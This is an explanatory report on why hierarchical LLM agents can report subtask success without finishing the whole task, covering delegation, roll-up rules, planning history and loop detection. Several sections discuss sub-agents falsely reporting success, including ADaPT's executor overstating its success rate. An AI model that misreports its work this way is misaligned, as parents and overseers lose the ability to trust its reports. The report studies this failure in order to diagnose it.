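# Local progress without global progress in hierarchical LLM agents

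## How LLM agents split a task and report back

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and reading the result. In a hierarchical system, an agent can also hand part of its work to another agent, which may hand part of that to a third. The user's original request is the root task, and each piece of work that one agent assigns to another is a subtask. Coding agents in everyday use already work this way. *Spine* (2026), a paper on long coding tasks, names OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as tools that can start child agents and collect their results.

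Suppose a user asks for a program with two modules that share an interface. One sub-agent changes the interface until the first module passes its tests, another changes it back so that the second module passes, and each truthfully reports success. The program still does not run, and the top-level agent may respond by assigning more subtasks.

Both sub-agents made local progress, since each moved closer to the goal of its own subtask. But the shared state of the work came no closer to completing the root task, so there was no global progress. A stall is a run in which sub-agents keep reporting success without global progress.

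### One delegation from start to finish

*Subagent Delegation*, the manual page for delegation in Nous Research's Hermes Agent, describes how a parent agent hands over a subtask. The parent calls a tool with two text fields, a goal and a context. The software then starts a child agent in a new conversation that contains none of the parent's history. The child has only those two fields to work from, apart from any files of project conventions that the software adds automatically. Nous Research warns against the goal "Fix the error" because the child cannot tell which error is meant. The recommended version gives the file, the line, the type of error, the function that causes it and the project's directory. The child starts without anything the parent leaves out, which can include the reason for the subtask.

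The child now works in its own terminal session, for up to 250 rounds of tool use by default. It can also delegate if its settings allow. The child decides for itself when it has finished, unless it runs out of rounds or someone stops it. It then writes a summary of what it did, what it found, which files it changed and what problems it met. Only this summary enters the parent's context. If the child writes in it that the subtask is done or progressing, the summary is a success report.

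The software marks a report "completed" when the child ends normally, even if the error in line 47 remains. For example, a parent can require the child's answer to follow a fixed data format. If the answer still breaks the format after one request for correction, the parent receives it with a warning, but the status is still "completed". Nous Research advises users to inspect results and verify what the children produced.

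Finally, the parent reads the summary and picks its next action. It can accept the result, check it, write a follow-up subtask for a new child, or declare its own task finished and report to the agent above it.

### The execution tree

Repeated delegation produces a tree. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) defines each node of this execution tree as one agent instance attempting one assigned task. The root holds the root task, and a node's children hold the subtasks it delegated. A node's depth is its distance from the root, and its branching is the number of children it creates.

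The number of agents grows quickly with each level of delegation. In an example from Nous Research, three levels with three children per agent end in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 agents at the bottom. In total, 39 agents below the root each write a report, but the root receives only three of them. What the other 36 agents wrote reaches the root only if their parents include it in their own reports.

Splitting stops at the base case, the condition under which a node acts for itself instead of delegating. The simplest version is a depth limit. Hermes Agent sets it to 1 by default, so children cannot delegate, while *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) sets it to 3 by default. In other designs, the base case depends on the subtask. In *ReCAP* (2025), for example, a node keeps splitting its first subtask until that subtask is an action it can execute directly.

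Without a base case, an agent can pass its whole task to a child with an identical prompt, the child can do the same, and no agent ever does any work. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a memory system for coding agents that guards against this without a depth limit. To delegate, a sub-agent must state which part of its task it is handing over and which part it will keep. If it can't name any work to keep, the software refuses the call and tells it to do the work itself. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that the chain must end because responsibility shrinks at every level, and they saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation.

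The guarantee looks weaker than claimed. The agent keeps a piece of text that the model writes, and the model could keep something trivial at each level, such as summarising the answer. The rule also does not apply to an agent that splits its work into parallel parts.

More important for stalls, any base case limits only how deep the tree can go, not how long the root can run. A parent whose children have all returned can keep creating new ones at the same depth until its budget runs out.

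### Why anyone builds systems this way

Gandhi and colleagues give three reasons for recursive delegation. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and each child starts with an empty window. Delegation also splits a large task into smaller, more manageable ones. Finally, children can work at the same time on subtasks that do not depend on each other.

Lumer and Paul tested the idea on Oolong, a benchmark whose questions require information from throughout a very long text. One of its documents has 1,772 labelled entries in 536,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A single coding agent tends to write a pattern-matching script for such a document because it cannot read every entry carefully. Lumer and Paul instead had the parent write a script that starts many sub-agents in parallel, each with its own tools and its own entry or group of entries, and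 then combines their answers. With GPT-5 for every agent, this design scored 81.36% on 199 questions, compared with a published score of 71.75% for Codex as a single agent with the same model. Lumer and Paul put the 95% interval for the gain at 4.2 to 14.8 points, treating the Codex score as fixed because they had no question-by-question results for it.

That is a real gain, but the task is nearly ideal for delegation. The entries are independent, so no sub-agent can make another's label wrong, and the script only has to combine the answers. Two modules that share an interface are much harder to delegate.

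The benefit of parallel work also varies with the task. Gandhi and colleagues found that 83.9% of delegations in a crafting game ran concurrently, compared with 1.6% in a web research task where each query depended on the answer to the previous one. *Spine* points out that delegation also adds overhead, since finer splitting means more agent runs and more messages between agents.

### ADaPT, and what changed after it

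Planning methods for LLMs used to be of two main kinds, which *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares. Some methods list every subtask before any work begins. This keeps the subtasks close to the original task, but a single error can make the plan fail unless the system can revise it. Other methods plan one or two subtasks at a time and adjust to the results, but over a long run the model may drift from the original goal.

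Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, proposed to try the task first and split it only on failure. Their procedure is a short recursive program around two LLM roles, an executor that acts and a planner that writes subtasks:

1. If the current depth exceeds a set maximum, return "false".
2. Otherwise, let the executor attempt the task. It ends by printing "task completed" or "task failed".
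3. If it completed the task, return "true".
4. If it failed, ask the planner for a short plan, typically three to five subtasks, joined by AND or OR.
5. Run the whole procedure on each subtask, one level deeper, combine the answers with the planner's AND or OR, and return the result.

In a simulated household, an agent might be asked to put a clean mug on a desk. If the executor fails, the planner splits the task into "find and take the mug" AND "clean it" AND "put it on the desk". If the executor then fails to find the mug, the planner splits that subtask into searching the countertop OR the cabinet OR the drawer, and only one search has to succeed.

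The method worked well for its time. With GPT-3.5, it solved 52% of tasks in a crafting game, compared with 19% for the executor alone, and 44% in a simulated web shop, compared with 32%. In the household game, it beat the executor alone by 28.3 points.

Its weak point was step 2, where the executor judges its own success. When Prasad and colleagues compared these judgments with the environment's own scoring, the two nearly agreed in the household and crafting games. In the web shop, where a product can match a request in part, the self-assessed success rate was more than 30 points too high. When the executor wrongly reported success, the program stopped with the wrong product in the basket, although further splitting might have helped. Step 5 also has a gap, because after a split the program derives the parent task's answer entirely from its subtasks' answers and never tests the parent task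 again.

A bad ADaPT run still ends quickly. Each node gets at most one plan, so with a maximum depth of 3 and five subtasks per plan, the executor runs at most 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 times.

Recursive agents from 2025 and 2026 no longer have that limit. In ADaPT, a fixed program splits a task only after a failure. In the newer systems, the model decides, before or after trying the task, how many children to create and what to ask of them. The children are complete agents. In Lumer and Paul's system, they can access files, run code, search the web and create children just as their parent can, but they cannot communicate with their siblings. The children return text or data, whereas ADaPT returns true or false. A parent that runs in a loop can read these reports, write new subtasks and repeat the process, which makes a long stall possible.

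Local progress without global progress can occur with only one level of delegation, as in the case of the two modules. Gandhi and colleagues classify Claude Code and Codex as systems with a single level of delegation.

### The roll-up rule

A parent must decide from its children's reports whether its own task is done. It usually does this with the roll-up rule, which counts a parent as done when all its children are done. ADaPT applies this rule whenever a plan joins its subtasks with AND.

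Write D(X) for "task X counts as done" and r(X) for the report of a node without children. The rule then has two lines:

- D(X) = r(X), if X has no subtasks
- D(X) = D(X₁) AND D(X₂) AND … AND D(Xₙ), if X has subtasks X₁ to Xₙ

Applying the second line repeatedly from the root down expands D(root) into one long AND over the reports at the bottom of the tree. Nothing in that expression refers to the root task. For the verdict to be right, every report has to be true, and completing the subtasks at each level has to complete their parent task.

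Marcus' *Hierarchical Task Decomposition* documents a system that assigns software tasks to agents through a shared task board. Each time an agent reports a finished subtask, the program divides the number of finished subtasks by the total and records the result as the parent task's percentage of progress. When all the subtasks are finished, it moves the parent to "Done" and starts any tasks that were waiting for it.

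The percentage is the share of subtasks finished, so a two-and-a-half-hour subtask counts as much as a one-hour subtask or one that nobody will need. The reported number can also differ from this share. In the page's own example, an authentication feature is at 66% with two of its four listed subtasks finished, although the formula gives 50%.

As a safeguard, Marcus's planner adds a final subtask to every split, which depends on all the others. The agent that takes it has to run end-to-end tests, confirm that the components work together and check the interfaces that the other subtasks were supposed to provide. In the two-module case, this agent would be the first to run the program, so the parent cannot reach "Done" from the two module reports alone.

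This improves on the bare rule but leaves it in place. The integration subtask is one more r(X) in the long AND. An agent carries it out and reports it finished, and the program counts that report like any other. The code on the page also has no branch that reopens a finished subtask when the integration tests fail.

Marcus is also meant to leave some tasks whole, including refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), on the grounds that such changes are atomic. This is sensible, since the parts of such a change depend on each other. However, Marcus's code checks a task's size before its type, so it would split any refactoring estimated at four hours or more.

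### Stalls and other failures

Three other kinds of failure can look like a stall from outside, and they call for different remedies.

If an agent repeats an action, such as calling the same tool with the same input and getting the same error, a program can detect this by comparing recent calls. The same check may never detect a stalled hierarchy, because each round may bring a newly worded subtask, a new child agent and a different code edit.

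Errors may also accumulate. If each step of a chain is right 99% of the time and any wrong step ruins the result, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026) describes how one local mistake in a multi-agent system, such as an invented fact or a wrong tool call, can spread through later rounds until its origin is hard to find. A run with such errors may well finish, but with a bad answer. A stall can happen even when every subtask is done correctly. In the two-module case, both sub-agents did what their subtasks asked, and their tests passed.

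In a deadlock, all activity stops because each agent is waiting for another agent or for a reply that never comes. This is easy to detect, and Hermes Agent has a monitor for it, which Nous Research calls a "stall monitor", using "stall" in a different sense from this report. The monitor tracks a background child's count of model calls, its current tool and the time of its last activity. If none of these changes for 450 seconds, or for 1,200 seconds while a tool is running, the monitor interrupts the child. It doesn't interrupt a child that shows any sign of activity, however long the run, so it would not stop a sub-agent that is changing the shared interface back for the fifth time.

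## When finishing the parts finishes the whole, and when it does not

Finishing the subtasks finishes the root task only under certain conditions. A simple measure of the remaining work, devised for this report, makes these conditions easier to state.

### Root distance and local distance

Let the root distance V measure the work remaining on the root task. V is zero when the root task is done and positive until then. Each node i has a local distance dᵢ, which is zero when its subtask is done. Local progress is a fall in dᵢ, and global progress is a fall in V. Nobody can observe V directly in a running system, and people may disagree about how to define it for a given task, but the argument only needs some reasonable definition.

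Suppose that two conditions hold:

- V = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ, where all the weights w are positive, and neither the weights nor the list of terms changes during the run.
- A node's work changes its own local distance and no other.

Local progress then adds up. If node 3 lowers d₃ by 2, V falls by 2w₃, whatever the other nodes are doing. Once every local distance is zero, V is zero too and the root task is done. Such a run can still be slow or run out of budget before V reaches zero, but it can't stall, because any node that makes local progress also makes global progress.

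The labelling task in Lumer and Paul's experiment comes close to this ideal because its entries are independent. V is the number of entries without a correct label, dᵢ is the number of such entries in sub-agent i's group, and every weight is 1.

Completion alone requires only a sound decomposition, one in which joint completion of the subtasks guarantees completion of the parent task. In terms of distances, V must be zero whenever all the dᵢ are zero at the same time. The roll-up rule does not check that the subtasks are all complete at the same time. It combines reports that children wrote at different times, so a subtask that one child finished at noon and another child broke at one o'clock still counts as done.

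### Four ways the sum can fail

Finishing every subtask does not finish the whole task if the subtasks leave out a requirement. For example, a user asks for an online booking system, and the parent creates subtasks for the calendar, the payment form and the confirmation email, but none for preventing two customers from booking the same slot. The root distance is V = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + m, where m stands for the uncovered requirement. All three children finish and report this accurately, but V remains at m. Under the roll-up rule, the parent declares success. If it instead tests the system, finds it unfinished and adds subtasks that still don't address double bookings, the run stalls.

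The parent can sometimes supply the missing part itself. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the root problem is to replace each word in a list of three with its length plus one, reverse the list and return the first two items. The model creates one subproblem for the replacement and one for the reversal, but none for returning only the first two items. The final answer is still correct because the model aims to solve the parent problem when it combines the results, and so drops the third number. A parent that only checked whether both subproblems were finished would have returned all three numbers.

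**Interference.** One node's work can raise another node's distance. In the two-module case, let each module's local distance be 0 if it passes its tests and 1 if it fails. Fixing the first module breaks the second, which moves (d₁, d₂) from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and fixing the second moves it back. With equal weights of 1, V stays at 1 forever, even though each edit produces a true success report. Unequal weights would make V rise and fall without lasting progress, because V returns to the same value whenever the code returns to the same state.

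The decomposition may well be sound here, since a version that passed both sets of tests could complete the program. But the child agents never reach a state in which both subtasks are done at once. Soundness is a property of the end state, so it does not guarantee that separate agents will reach that state.

A sub-agent might clean up a module that the final program never loads. The subtask may be clear, difficult and properly finished, but its weight in V is zero. Marcus's task board would still raise the parent's percentage. One such subtask only wastes money, but a parent that keeps assigning them makes no progress on the whole task, even if every report it receives is true.

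Finishing a subtask can add new terms to V during the run. For example, a child might upgrade a library and break five function calls elsewhere in the program. Each broken call becomes a new subtask and a new term in V. If each finished subtask adds, on average, one new subtask of equal weight, V does not fall.

A list of subtasks can also grow while the run is making progress. If the five calls needed changing anyway, V included them from the start, and only the parent's estimate of V was too low. A parent that only counts open subtasks cannot tell this discovered work from work that the agents created, because the list looks the same in both cases.

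### The Sussman anomaly

In the 1970s, planning researchers studied interference using a problem with three toy blocks. Tate (1975) takes the problem from Gerald Sussman's description of HACKER, a program that solved problems with a library of procedures and wrote new ones when none fitted. HACKER is the subject of Sussman's thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973). Tate reports that HACKER treated the blocks problem as an anomalous situation, hence the name "Sussman anomaly".

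Blocks A and B stand on a table, and C stands on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A hand can move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. The obvious way to split the goal is into two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C". This decomposition is sound because the tower is complete when both subgoals hold at the same time.

Suppose a planner works on one subgoal at a time, takes the most direct route to each, and starts with "A on B". The following table shows its moves. The last column gives the fewest moves still needed to complete the tower, which can serve as the root distance.

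| Move | Subgoals true afterwards | Root distance |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | 3 |
| C to the table | none | 2 |
| A onto B | A on B | 3 |
| A to the table | none | 2 |
| B onto C | B on C | 1 |
| A onto B | both | 0 |

When the planner puts A on B, it achieves its first subgoal, and a sub-agent with the subtask "A on B" could truthfully report success. But the root distance rises from 2 back to its starting value of 3. B cannot move with A on top of it, so the planner has to undo the first subgoal to achieve the second.

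Starting with "B on C" is worse. C already has a clear top, so the planner can put B on it in one move. That move leaves both B and C stacked above A and raises the root distance from 3 to 4. If the planner continues in the same way, it needs seven moves in total.

The shortest plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. It starts on the subgoal "A on B", switches to "B on C", then returns to finish "A on B". The lecture notes *Blocks World* derive this plan from a longer one by deleting actions that cancel each other out, and conclude that most problems of this kind require a planner to work on the subproblems together.

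The anomaly is milder than the case of the two modules. A planner that keeps returning to whichever subgoal is false will complete the tower, because its second attempt at "A on B" starts from a better position than its first. Nau (1993) therefore discusses the anomaly as a problem of finding a good plan rather than any plan. The two sub-agents with the shared interface make no such progress, because each of their attempts restores a state that the other has already rejected.

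Retrying only works if the planner can detect which subgoals are still true. Tate describes how STRIPS, an early planning program, carries on without detecting that its later moves have undone the subgoal "A on B". The roll-up rule has the same problem, because it still accepts an old success report after someone has undone the work.

### What planners did about interacting subgoals

HACKER had a mechanism for catching such losses. In Sussman's *Progress Report* (1973), the program achieves one part of a goal, marks it as protected and moves on to the next, then removes the protections at the end. A move that would undo a protected part therefore counts as a bug in the program. Tate's *Interacting Goals in Problem Solving* (1974) adds a "holding period", the time for which an achieved goal has to remain true while the planner works on the others. Applied to LLM agents, this would mean retesting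 a result after the parent receives the success report, until the holding period ends.

Protection detects interference but does not resolve it. In one of Sussman's examples, blocks A and B both have to go on top of C. HACKER puts A in the middle of C, which leaves no room for B, and it can't take A off because "A on C" is protected. It makes room by pushing A towards the edge. HACKER also records its moves, and two moves of the same block in a row are a sign that the block should have gone to the right place the first time. So it rewrites the first subgoal to put A at the edge from the start. Sussman had not yet coded this part and describes it as a plan.

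The first subgoal, "A on C", did not specify something that mattered only to the other subgoal. The Sussman anomaly is similar. "B on C" would be a good first subgoal if the planner moved C to the table before putting B on C. But C's top is already clear, so "B on C" alone gives no reason to move C. The reason comes from "A on B", which a sub-agent working only on "B on C" would not know about.

Two later approaches dropped the assumption that a planner can solve dependent subgoals separately and join the solutions afterwards. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, represented a plan as a partial ordering of actions, so the planner did not have to decide too early which subgoal came first. Waldinger (1981), in *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously*, proposed making a plan for one goal and then modifying it until it also achieved the other.

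Planning methods also rely on information that a hierarchy of LLM agents usually lacks. In the blocks world, one program has access to all the subgoals, and a few rules specify exactly what each move changes. A parent agent knows all the subtasks it has written, but it has no list of what a given code edit will break, and each child may know only its own subtask. Planning research therefore explains the problem well but offers no ready-made solution for agents that edit code.

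Some LLM systems handle a simpler form of dependence, where one subtask needs another's result. In the method of Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues, the model labels each subproblem and can use that label inside another, for example "reverse the list P-1". The software then solves P-1 first and inserts its answer. This would not help with the two modules, where either order breaks something. Interference requires a shared object that several agents can alter, such as a file or a database, so it can't occur in their system, where each subproblem returns text that no other subproblem can change.

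### Kotawala's theorem on separate forecasts

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studies systems that combine several LLM components' probability estimates for different events into a joint forecast. For such forecasts, there is an exact condition under which locally correct parts always fit together. A forecast is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. For example, if exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities have to sum to 1.

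The theorem applies when each question belongs to exactly one component and the system copies that component's estimate into the joint forecast, which Kotawala calls "owner-selected aggregation". Let L be the set of joint forecasts in which every component is coherent on its own questions, and let G be the set of joint forecasts that are coherent as a whole. Every forecast in G is also in L. The theorem is that local coherence guarantees global coherence for all inputs if and only if G = L. This means the joint constraints must factor into local ones, with no extra constraint that ties one component's questions to another's.

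The proof is short in both directions. If G = L, then a joint forecast whose parts are all coherent is in L and therefore in G. In that case, the squared distance to the nearest coherent forecast also splits into a sum with one term per component, much like a root distance that is a sum of local distances. If G is smaller than L, then some joint forecast is in L but not in G. When each component holds its own part of that forecast, every part is coherent but the joint forecast is not.

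One of Kotawala's examples asks which sector will produce the largest IPO of a US AI start-up in 2026: infrastructure, model labs, applications or other. Four models each received a yes-or-no question about one sector, with no mention of the other three. Their probability estimates were 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which sum to 2.50 instead of 1. Checking each estimate separately would not have revealed the problem, since any number between 0 and 1 is coherent by itself.

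Kotawala measures the incoherence by the "residual", the straight-line distance from the joint forecast to the nearest coherent one. Here it is (2.497 − 1)/√4 ≈ 0.749, the largest in a set of 100 such questions. Subtracting 0.374 from each estimate brings the sum to 1 and the residual to zero. Kotawala warns that the corrected forecast, though coherent, can still be badly wrong.

The main experiment had 1,876 cases, each a small group of logically linked questions that Kotawala distributed at random among four mid-sized models. Kotawala first adjusted each model's forecasts to be coherent for the whole group, so any incoherence had to come from combining different components. The assembled forecast was incoherent in these shares of cases:

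- 94% where the questions covered a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes
- 66% where one question was the negation of the other
- 43% where one event was "A or B"
- 33% where one event was "A and B"

Disagreement between different models explains part of the result, but 22% to 60% of the average residual remained when Kotawala used four separate runs of the same model. With stronger models, the incoherence was smaller but no less frequent. On the 268 cases with mutually exclusive outcomes, a group that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (with reasoning switched off) was incoherent 97.8% of the time, compared with 94% for the mid-sized models. Its mean residual was 0.072, compared with their 0.118.

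Kotawala then tried three fixes that relied on the LLMs themselves, and none of them eliminated the incoherence:

- **Web search results for each model.** The mean residual rose from 0.260 to 0.283 on 30 questions.
- **A prompt that made the set of outcomes explicit.** The mean residual was 0.066 on the same 30 questions, but 53% of them still exceeded 0.05.
- **Another LLM to combine the estimates.** The mean residual fell from 0.214 to 0.028 on 100 questions. It still exceeded 0.05 on 15% of them, and seven questions got worse.

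Only the web search made things worse overall. It gave each model more information about its own question but none about how the questions were connected. The other two fixes addressed the connection and removed most of the incoherence, so "failed" is a harsh word for them. Kotawala also tested a frontier reasoning model that could delegate questions to the specialists and then submit the final forecast itself. It left no measurable incoherence in any of 200 trials but needed about 6.7 calls per outcome. The mathematical correction achieves the same with one call per outcome, but Kotawala acknowledges that it has the advantage of being given the constraint explicitly, whereas the LLMs had to infer it from text.

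In another test, closer to delegation, Kotawala compared two groups of specialists on 20 questions. The first group saw only their own outcome. The second also saw the other outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must sum to 1, and the other specialists' earlier estimates. The mean residual was 0.519 for the first group and 0.298 for the second. The second group's residual was lower on 16 questions and higher on three, but it did not reach zero on any. Because the second group received both the rule and the other estimates, the test can't show which of them helped.

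The theorem is about probabilities and applies to tasks only by analogy. Suppose two modules can each use an old or a new interface and pass their own tests with either, but the program needs both to use the same one. All four combinations pass the local tests, but only two satisfy the root task. No test of a single module can rule out a mismatch. If the parent specifies the new interface in both subtasks before delegating them, only one combination remains, and it works. This makes the subtasks independent, but the parent risks choosing the wrong interface before anyone has tried it.

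The analogy has limits. Four estimates that sum to 2.50 can't all be accurate, so at least some of the local answers in the IPO example are wrong, even though each is coherent. In a stall, every success report can be true. The theorem also describes a single assembly, in which no component undoes another's work over time, so it resembles an unsound decomposition more than interference. The constraint that the probabilities sum to 1 is also unusually simple. For most software tasks, nobody could write down all the constraints between the subtasks.

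### Separating false reports from bad decomposition

Every failure in V can occur even when all success reports are true. Some reports are false, however, and the two problems look the same at the top of the tree. In both cases, every subtask counts as done but the root task is unfinished.

A calculation with invented numbers separates them. Take only the runs in which every subtask reports success, and let:

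- t be the probability that all the reports are true
- s be the probability that the whole task succeeds if they are
- f be the probability that it succeeds if at least one is false

The root task then succeeds with probability ts + (1 − t)f. With t = 0.8, s = 0.7 and f = 0.1, this is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the root task is complete in only 58% of the runs in which every subtask is reported as successful.

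The remaining 42% has two parts. In 24% of runs (0.8 × 0.3), all the reports are true but the whole task still fails, because the decomposition was flawed or finished work was not kept intact. In the other 18% (0.2 × 0.9), at least one report is false. If a perfect checker ensured that every report was true and s stayed the same, the success rate would rise to 70%. If the decomposition were perfect and the reports stayed as they were, it would rise to 82%. With these numbers, better decomposition would raise the success rate twice as much as better reporting.

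The result reverses when t = 0.6, s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The success rate is again 58%, but true reports would raise it to 90%, while a perfect decomposition would raise it only to 64%. So the overall success rate can't show which problem a system has. Finding out requires testing every subtask against its own goal and then testing the root task. How often sub-agents falsely report success differs between tasks and has to be measured.

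Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues made a similar separation for a simple task, taking one letter from each word in a list and joining the letters. They measured separately how often Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, split a problem correctly, solved the smallest pieces correctly and merged the results correctly. Mistakes in the smallest pieces often carried over into the parent's answer, even though the researchers invited the model to correct them during merging. When the model was given worked examples of the task, decomposition began to outperform the strongest alternative only at a list length somewhere between 20 and 50 words. On shorter lists, the extra steps introduced more errors than they prevented.

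The number of subtasks also matters. If reports are true or false independently of each other, each of five reports must be about 95.6% reliable for all five to be true 80% of the time. At the same reliability, 20 reports would all be true only 41% of the time. With s and f still at 0.7 and 0.1, the root task would then be complete in about 35% of the runs in which every subtask reports success. A finer split can make each subtask easier and each report more reliable, but reliability has to rise quickly to make up for the larger number of reports.

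## How a hierarchy keeps working without advancing

### The two modules, round by round

Suppose the two modules share a software library, and the program can load only one version of it at a time, selected by a single line in a configuration file. Module X calls a function that exists only in version 2, and module Y calls one that exists only in version 1. The program initially loads version 1, so Y passes its tests and X fails.

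The parent runs the program, gets an error from module X and creates a child with the subtask "make module X pass its tests". The child raises the version to 2, runs X's tests and reports success. The parent runs the program again and gets an error from module Y. A second child lowers the version to 1, runs Y's tests and reports success.

| Round | Subtask | Library version afterwards | Module X | Module Y | True success reports so far |
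|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1 | fails | passes | 0 |
| 1 | make X pass | 2 | passes | fails | 1 |
| 2 | make Y pass | 1 | fails | passes | 2 |
| 3 | make X pass | 2 | passes | fails | 3 |
| 4 | make Y pass | 1 | fails | passes | 4 |

After every round, one of the two modules passes, the same as before round 1. By the end of round 4, the parent has received four accurate reports of success, but the program is the same as it was at the start.

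Unless the parent mentions it, neither child knows that an earlier child chose the current version on purpose, so neither can detect the problem from its own subtask. The parent is better able to detect it because it receives every report. But a report such as "all tests of module X now pass" may leave out the configuration line, and the program's error messages list missing functions, not versions.

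Under the roll-up rule, the parent would stop after round 2 because X and Y would each have a success report, and would deliver a broken program. A parent that runs the program avoids this mistake, but it never stops if it responds to each error with the same kind of subtask.

A child could make both modules pass by rewriting Y's call to work with version 2. However, lowering the version takes one edit, and the subtask gives the child no reason to prefer the longer repair. The parent could add "keep the library at version 2" to the subtask, but only if it has noticed the conflict.

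### Planning that creates more planning

A hierarchy can also stall by delegating through more and more levels. In the simplest case, an agent passes on its whole task unchanged, but the subtasks can also differ at every level. Suppose the root agent's task is to move a company's website to a new server. It delegates "plan the migration" to a child agent. That child delegates "list the risks", "define the phases" and "set criteria for completing each phase", and the agent setting the criteria asks another to compare methods for setting criteria.

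Every node returns a document that its parent asked for, so the success reports are true. The website is still on the old server.

An instruction to keep splitting until each task is "atomic" does not rule this out. *Eureka* (2026), a design for agents that do scientific research, states that the system needs a budget or a separate stopping rule unless some quantity falls with every split. Such a quantity is hard to name in the migration example. "Set criteria for each phase" sounds narrower than "plan the migration" but can produce just as much further planning.

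### Replanning when every child succeeded

When a whole-task check fails, the parent can start with a child that reported failure, but if every child succeeded, the records don't show where to start. The parent then usually writes a new plan. Because the same model is working from the same task description, the new plan may well leave out the same requirement, such as the booking system's rule against double bookings.

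*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) calls repeated replanning without progress a "failure loop". In a survey of 70 open-source agent projects, Wei found these loops common in systems that organise work as a graph and rare in state machines, which move between a fixed set of states. The observations are qualitative, so the survey gives no rate.

As a remedy, Wei proposes that the system first retry a failed step, then repair the plan locally, and replan only if both fail. Each plan would also stay unchanged until a new numbered version replaced it, so someone could compare the second plan with the first. Wei has not built or tested the design. Its first stage also seems to offer little when every step has succeeded, because there is nothing to retry.

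Mathematical proofs allow a stronger remedy. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes agents that write machine-checked proofs about the timing of real-time software. The main agent splits a difficult lemma (an intermediate theorem) into subgoals and writes a proof skeleton with the command "admit" in place of each missing part. The Rocq proof checker then verifies that the lemma follows from the subgoals. If a sub-agent fails to prove a subgoal, the main agent keeps the subgoals already proved and splits the failed one further.

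Here, proving every subgoal also proves the lemma, because the Rocq checker has confirmed that the decomposition is sound and a later proof cannot make an earlier one invalid. The parent may still choose a subgoal that is false or too hard, but then the child working on it fails, and the failure identifies the subgoal. Most tasks that people give to agents have no equivalent check.

### Questions whose answers change nothing

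A planner can keep its workers busy without learning anything new. Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, studied this with a logic puzzle. Four people live in a row of four houses, and each house has its own colour, pet and drink. All workers know that the bird is in house 1, that Bob lives in the blue house 2 and drinks tea, and that Carol lives in house 3 and drinks coffee. Each worker also has two private clues:

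- **Worker A:** Alice lives in the red house, and the person with the bird drinks milk.
- **Worker B:** the green house is immediately to the right of the blue one, and Bob lives next to the dog.
- **Worker C:** David does not live in house 1, and the fish is not in the yellow house.

No worker can solve the puzzle alone, and the workers can't talk to each other. In each round, an LLM planner chooses a worker and something to ask about. The planner sees a summary of the remaining possibilities, its own recent decisions, the round number and the number of rounds since the last progress, but not the private clues. A round counts as progress if it changes the shared record of possibilities. Several rounds without progress prompt the planner to replan, and a longer series ends the run.

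Osama and colleagues compared LLM workers with symbolic workers, which are logic programs that eliminate a possibility only if their clues rule it out. The LLM workers received their clues either in plain language or in the style of Prolog, a logic programming language.

| Workers | Rounds | Rounds with progress | Unjustified eliminations | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, plain language | 48 | 13 | 4 | yes |
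| LLM, Prolog style | 40 | 14 | 12 | yes |
| Symbolic | 31 | 5 | 0 | no |

The symbolic workers gave only valid answers, but the planner kept asking similar questions until the run ended. The LLM workers solved the puzzle, but they ruled out possibilities that their own clues left open. The study counted 88.9% of their actions as complying with their clues in the plain-language run and 81.0% in the Prolog-style run, so their success may have depended partly on lucky guesses.

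Osama and colleagues attribute the symbolic run's stagnation to the planner. They tested three configurations of the symbolic system, including one that let the planner ask about several unknowns at once, and all three stagnated after three to five rounds with progress.

That conclusion has a problem, because the paper gives the clue about the dog in two forms. In the main text, the dog has to be next door to Bob. In the appendix, the clue applies only if Bob and the dog are in different houses, so Bob could own the dog. This second form gives the puzzle another solution, in which Bob has the dog and Carol has the fish. If the symbolic workers used this form, no series of questions could have led them to the expected answer, and an LLM worker could have reached it only by eliminating a possibility without justification. All the violations in the plain-language run came from worker B, which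 had this clue.

It is unclear which form the workers used. One useful test would be to run a simple program that asks every worker about every unknown in turn until nothing changes. If that solved the puzzle, the planner would be at fault, but Osama and colleagues report no such run. They also don't name the planner's model, and they give no figures for their claim that a version with additional checks solved the puzzle. The study shows that locally valid work can stop advancing, but with only one puzzle it is weak evidence about why.

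Their progress counter would not stop the two-module loop. The library version changes in every round, which changes the shared record and would reset the counter to zero.

### Loops without a limit in published code

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for endless loops in 6,549 Python projects on GitHub that use LLM agents. They define an "infinite agentic loop" as a path that can repeatedly trigger model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective limit. Their program, IAL-Scan, looks for such paths without running the code:

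1. It translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, changes of state, conditions for continuing and limits.
2. It connects these into a graph and finds the cycles, where execution can return to an earlier point.
3. It keeps a cycle if each pass can repeat an expensive operation or add to stored data, such as the message history.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.

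The first step requires a model of each agent framework, because many loops aren't written as loops in the project's own code. For example, a developer may only register a tool, and the framework then calls it and sends the result back to the LLM. IAL-Scan covers eight frameworks.

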